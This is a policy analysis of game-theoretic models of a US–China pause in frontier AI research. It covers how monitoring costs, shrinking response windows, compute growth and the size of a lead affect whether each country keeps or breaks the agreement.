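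The deterrence in this game is weaker than a defence ministry would want. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats still has a 68% chance of succeeding. Each country complies anyway, because the extra payoff of 0.7 from a breakout isn't worth a 32% risk of ending up in a race. Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month even at the start of the pause, about three and a half times what either country would pay for. Even if an agreement passes both tests, both countries will still race if each expects the other to cheat.

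### Why the response window shrinks

A pause stops research on more capable AI, but it doesn't stop companies installing chips. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year, while the gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the pause. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 has four times the research capacity it had on the first day, so it closes the gap much faster than if it had started on the first day.

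| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but each country would lose more from the monitoring than it would gain from the pause, so both would rather race. A government that tracked only the gap between the models would get no warning of this.

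Cheaper monitoring extends cooperation the most. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, halving the cost of monitoring lowers the critical window to 3.45 months, and cooperation holds through month 31.8. By then, too little of the pause remains for a country that cheated to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much as Gan assumes, the countries never sign. Speed of response matters nearly as much. If a paused country needs one month to restart its research after an alarm, the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay lowers it to month 10.9. Paused laboratories would therefore do well to keep their teams and plans ready.

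The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and verify it. In Gan's model the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If it learned as fast as the leader, the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month joint pause would fall by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan reduces the game's 10% risk by the same proportion, to 6.8%. Keeping the pause is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, while a breakout is worth no more than before. The critical window falls to 5.44 months and cooperation lasts through month 25.5. The gain disappears if verifying the safety work adds more than about 27% to the cost of monitoring.

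### Near-equal rivals, and what a US lead does to a treaty

A follower with more compute of its own catches up sooner, so an agreement with it ends sooner. If the US had about 14 times China's research compute, cooperation would last eight months, and it would last slightly longer at IFP's estimate of 16 to 1. At about 6 to 1, it would last two and a half months. At Parrack's estimate of 3.5 to 1, it would last almost no time. At 2 to 1, the window would be below the critical value from the first day, so the agreement could not begin.

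If the two countries' models were equally good, a country that cheated would be ahead from its first secret advance. How long an agreement lasts would then depend on how large a lead the cheating country needs before the other side can't recover. If that lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation lasts through month 12.4, but if it is six months, no agreement holds.

A US lead therefore gives a treaty time to work, so policies that preserve the lead are useful for an agreement as well as for the race. Selling China enough chips to double its compute would shorten both China's lag and the time a treaty has to work. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls keep compute in fewer countries, so fewer governments must take part in verification.

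A bigger lead can also give the follower less reason to stay in the agreement. Gan's main example assumes the countries would split control evenly if they raced. If the leader would win 55% of it instead, the follower gains less from the pause and more from a breakout, and cooperation ends in month 10.8. At 60%, it ends in month 2.9. If the follower would win 55%, cooperation lasts through month 25.7. The longer window and the follower's worse terms have opposite effects on how long cooperation lasts. The net effect of a bigger lead is unknown because Gan doesn't model how the leader's share depends on its lead.

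*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a different game in which the same tension appears. Two countries each race or pause, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of superintelligence. The outcome depends mostly on how bad a loss of control would be compared with how good a safe win would be. If the countries are level, the loser gets nothing and luck plays a small part, the paper's formulas imply that both race whenever a loss of control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, it is stable for both to pause and also for both to race, and which happens depends on trust.

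If one country in the game has a lead slightly larger than the other could gain by racing while the leader paused, the leader becomes much more willing to pause. The laggard will join it only if a loss of control is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, up from 1.6 when neither country leads. If it is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The US may therefore have to offer China more if it is confident in its lead than if it is anxious about it.

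### How much rests on the assumptions

Gan's dates depend on numbers that nobody can measure, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The order of the four outcomes matters even more than the size of their values. Gan ranks a successful breakout as the best outcome, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that description of the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that governments which put their own survival first face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather stop if it could be sure that the other had. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, are more cautious. They find that countries may race even when they think the risks outweigh the advantage of being first, but that cooperation is more stable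 in that case.

A small change to Gan's inputs turns one game into the other. If governments put the chance of catastrophe after a breakout at 34% instead of 20%, a breakout is worth 2.5, the same as keeping the pause. Neither government then gains by breaking out, so no monitoring is needed to deter it. The shrinking window therefore matters most for a government that believes it could probably win safely. This result requires both governments to hold the pessimistic view and each to know that the other does, and talks about risk could help with that.

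More danger doesn't always help cooperation, though. Gan also ran the game with the risks from the paper's main scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart after catching a cheat, so its threat to do so isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause eventually lowers the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat works from the start, but the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately.

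Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader. This window should shrink as the leader's compute grows. If 12 months of full-speed progress by the leader is decisive, the shrinking window ends cooperation at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. On the other hand, the game treats the leader as beaten once the follower passes the leader's frozen models. In the physical model, the leader still reaches superhuman AI first, in month 39.6, even if it waits out the whole 36 months. A government that cared only about getting there first would therefore have less to fear from a Chinese breakout than the game implies.

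The model also assumes that a cheat has more chips than it could easily hide. Gan's follower cheats by continuing its normal research programme, which speeds up as the whole country's compute grows. If inspectors tracked every new chip into a monitored data centre, a secret project would have only the chips it had hidden at the outset, and its window would hardly shrink. A government could seize the monitored data centres to get more chips, but its rival would know straight away.

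The cost of monitoring in Gan's example could be too high or too low. It takes more than half of what each country gains from the pause, even at the start. Coe and Vaynman regard inspectors' budgets as negligible next to the cost of arming, and the AI Futures Project puts the initial equipment for Plan A at less than $10 billion. If money were the only concern, the agreement could last much longer. But Gan leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn secrets, which sank the interwar talks and could matter more than any budget to a country ahead in AI.

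Finally, the game has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more would leave less room for a pause. Finke assumes that some country outside the agreement might build frontier AI, so the proposal lets members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke would leave the clause out if there were no such country. The US used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and most countries still dispute whether North Korea lawfully used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

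### A five-year pause, and a cap on compute

Plan A's second pause lasts five years, from 2035 to 2040, and Gan's baseline agreement fails less than a third of the way through that period. Planning for a longer pause doesn't help. When Gan doubled both the length of the pause and the time AI takes to advance at full speed, cooperation still ended at month 19.1, or at month 27.8 with matched safety research. Extending Gan's equations to the end of a five-year pause gives a response window of little more than a month. For the agreement to last that long, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes, and a country that took a month to restart would have almost no time left.

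That is a strong argument against signing a five-year pause with fixed inspection rules, but a weaker one against a long pause whose rules tighten as the window shrinks, or one renewed in shorter stages. Arms treaties have often combined a fixed term with a chance to renew. START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, ran for 15 years with an option to extend it by five. Finke suggests a five-year term for AI, during which a new organisation would work out when the limits could safely rise. If the members couldn't agree on its conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. On Gan's figures, they would need to review the inspections long before the fifth year.

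The other remedy is to stop or slow the growth of compute, because that growth shrinks the window. If both countries froze their compute on the first day, the catch-up time in Gan's equations would stay at about 15 months for as long as the freeze held. Gan assumes that compute quadruples every year, but according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, OpenAI's compute stock has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, compute would take about 33 months to grow as much as it does in Gan's first 18.9 months. If compute instead doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

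A cap on compute wouldn't stop algorithms from improving, as Finke points out, so AI would still make some progress, though how much is disputed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as driven by investment in compute, so the length of tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to compute. If that is right, a cap would slow a secret project's algorithmic progress as well as its experiments. But the model excludes the possibility that AI could speed up its own development through better software alone, the case that most worries people who want a pause.

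Capping compute would also lock in China's disadvantage in chips for as long as the cap lasted, which would make it harder for Beijing to accept than a pause in research. It would also limit how much both countries could use existing AI in their economies. Under Plan A, data centre construction would continue, so the plan relies on inspection and on putting each country's new sites where the other could seize them or force their owner to destroy the chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend early work on chips that can run finished models but can't train new ones. If all new chips were of that kind, companies could serve more customers without speeding up a forbidden training run. But automated researchers are finished models too and would run on those chips, so the more of the research AI does, the less such a limit would protect the response window.
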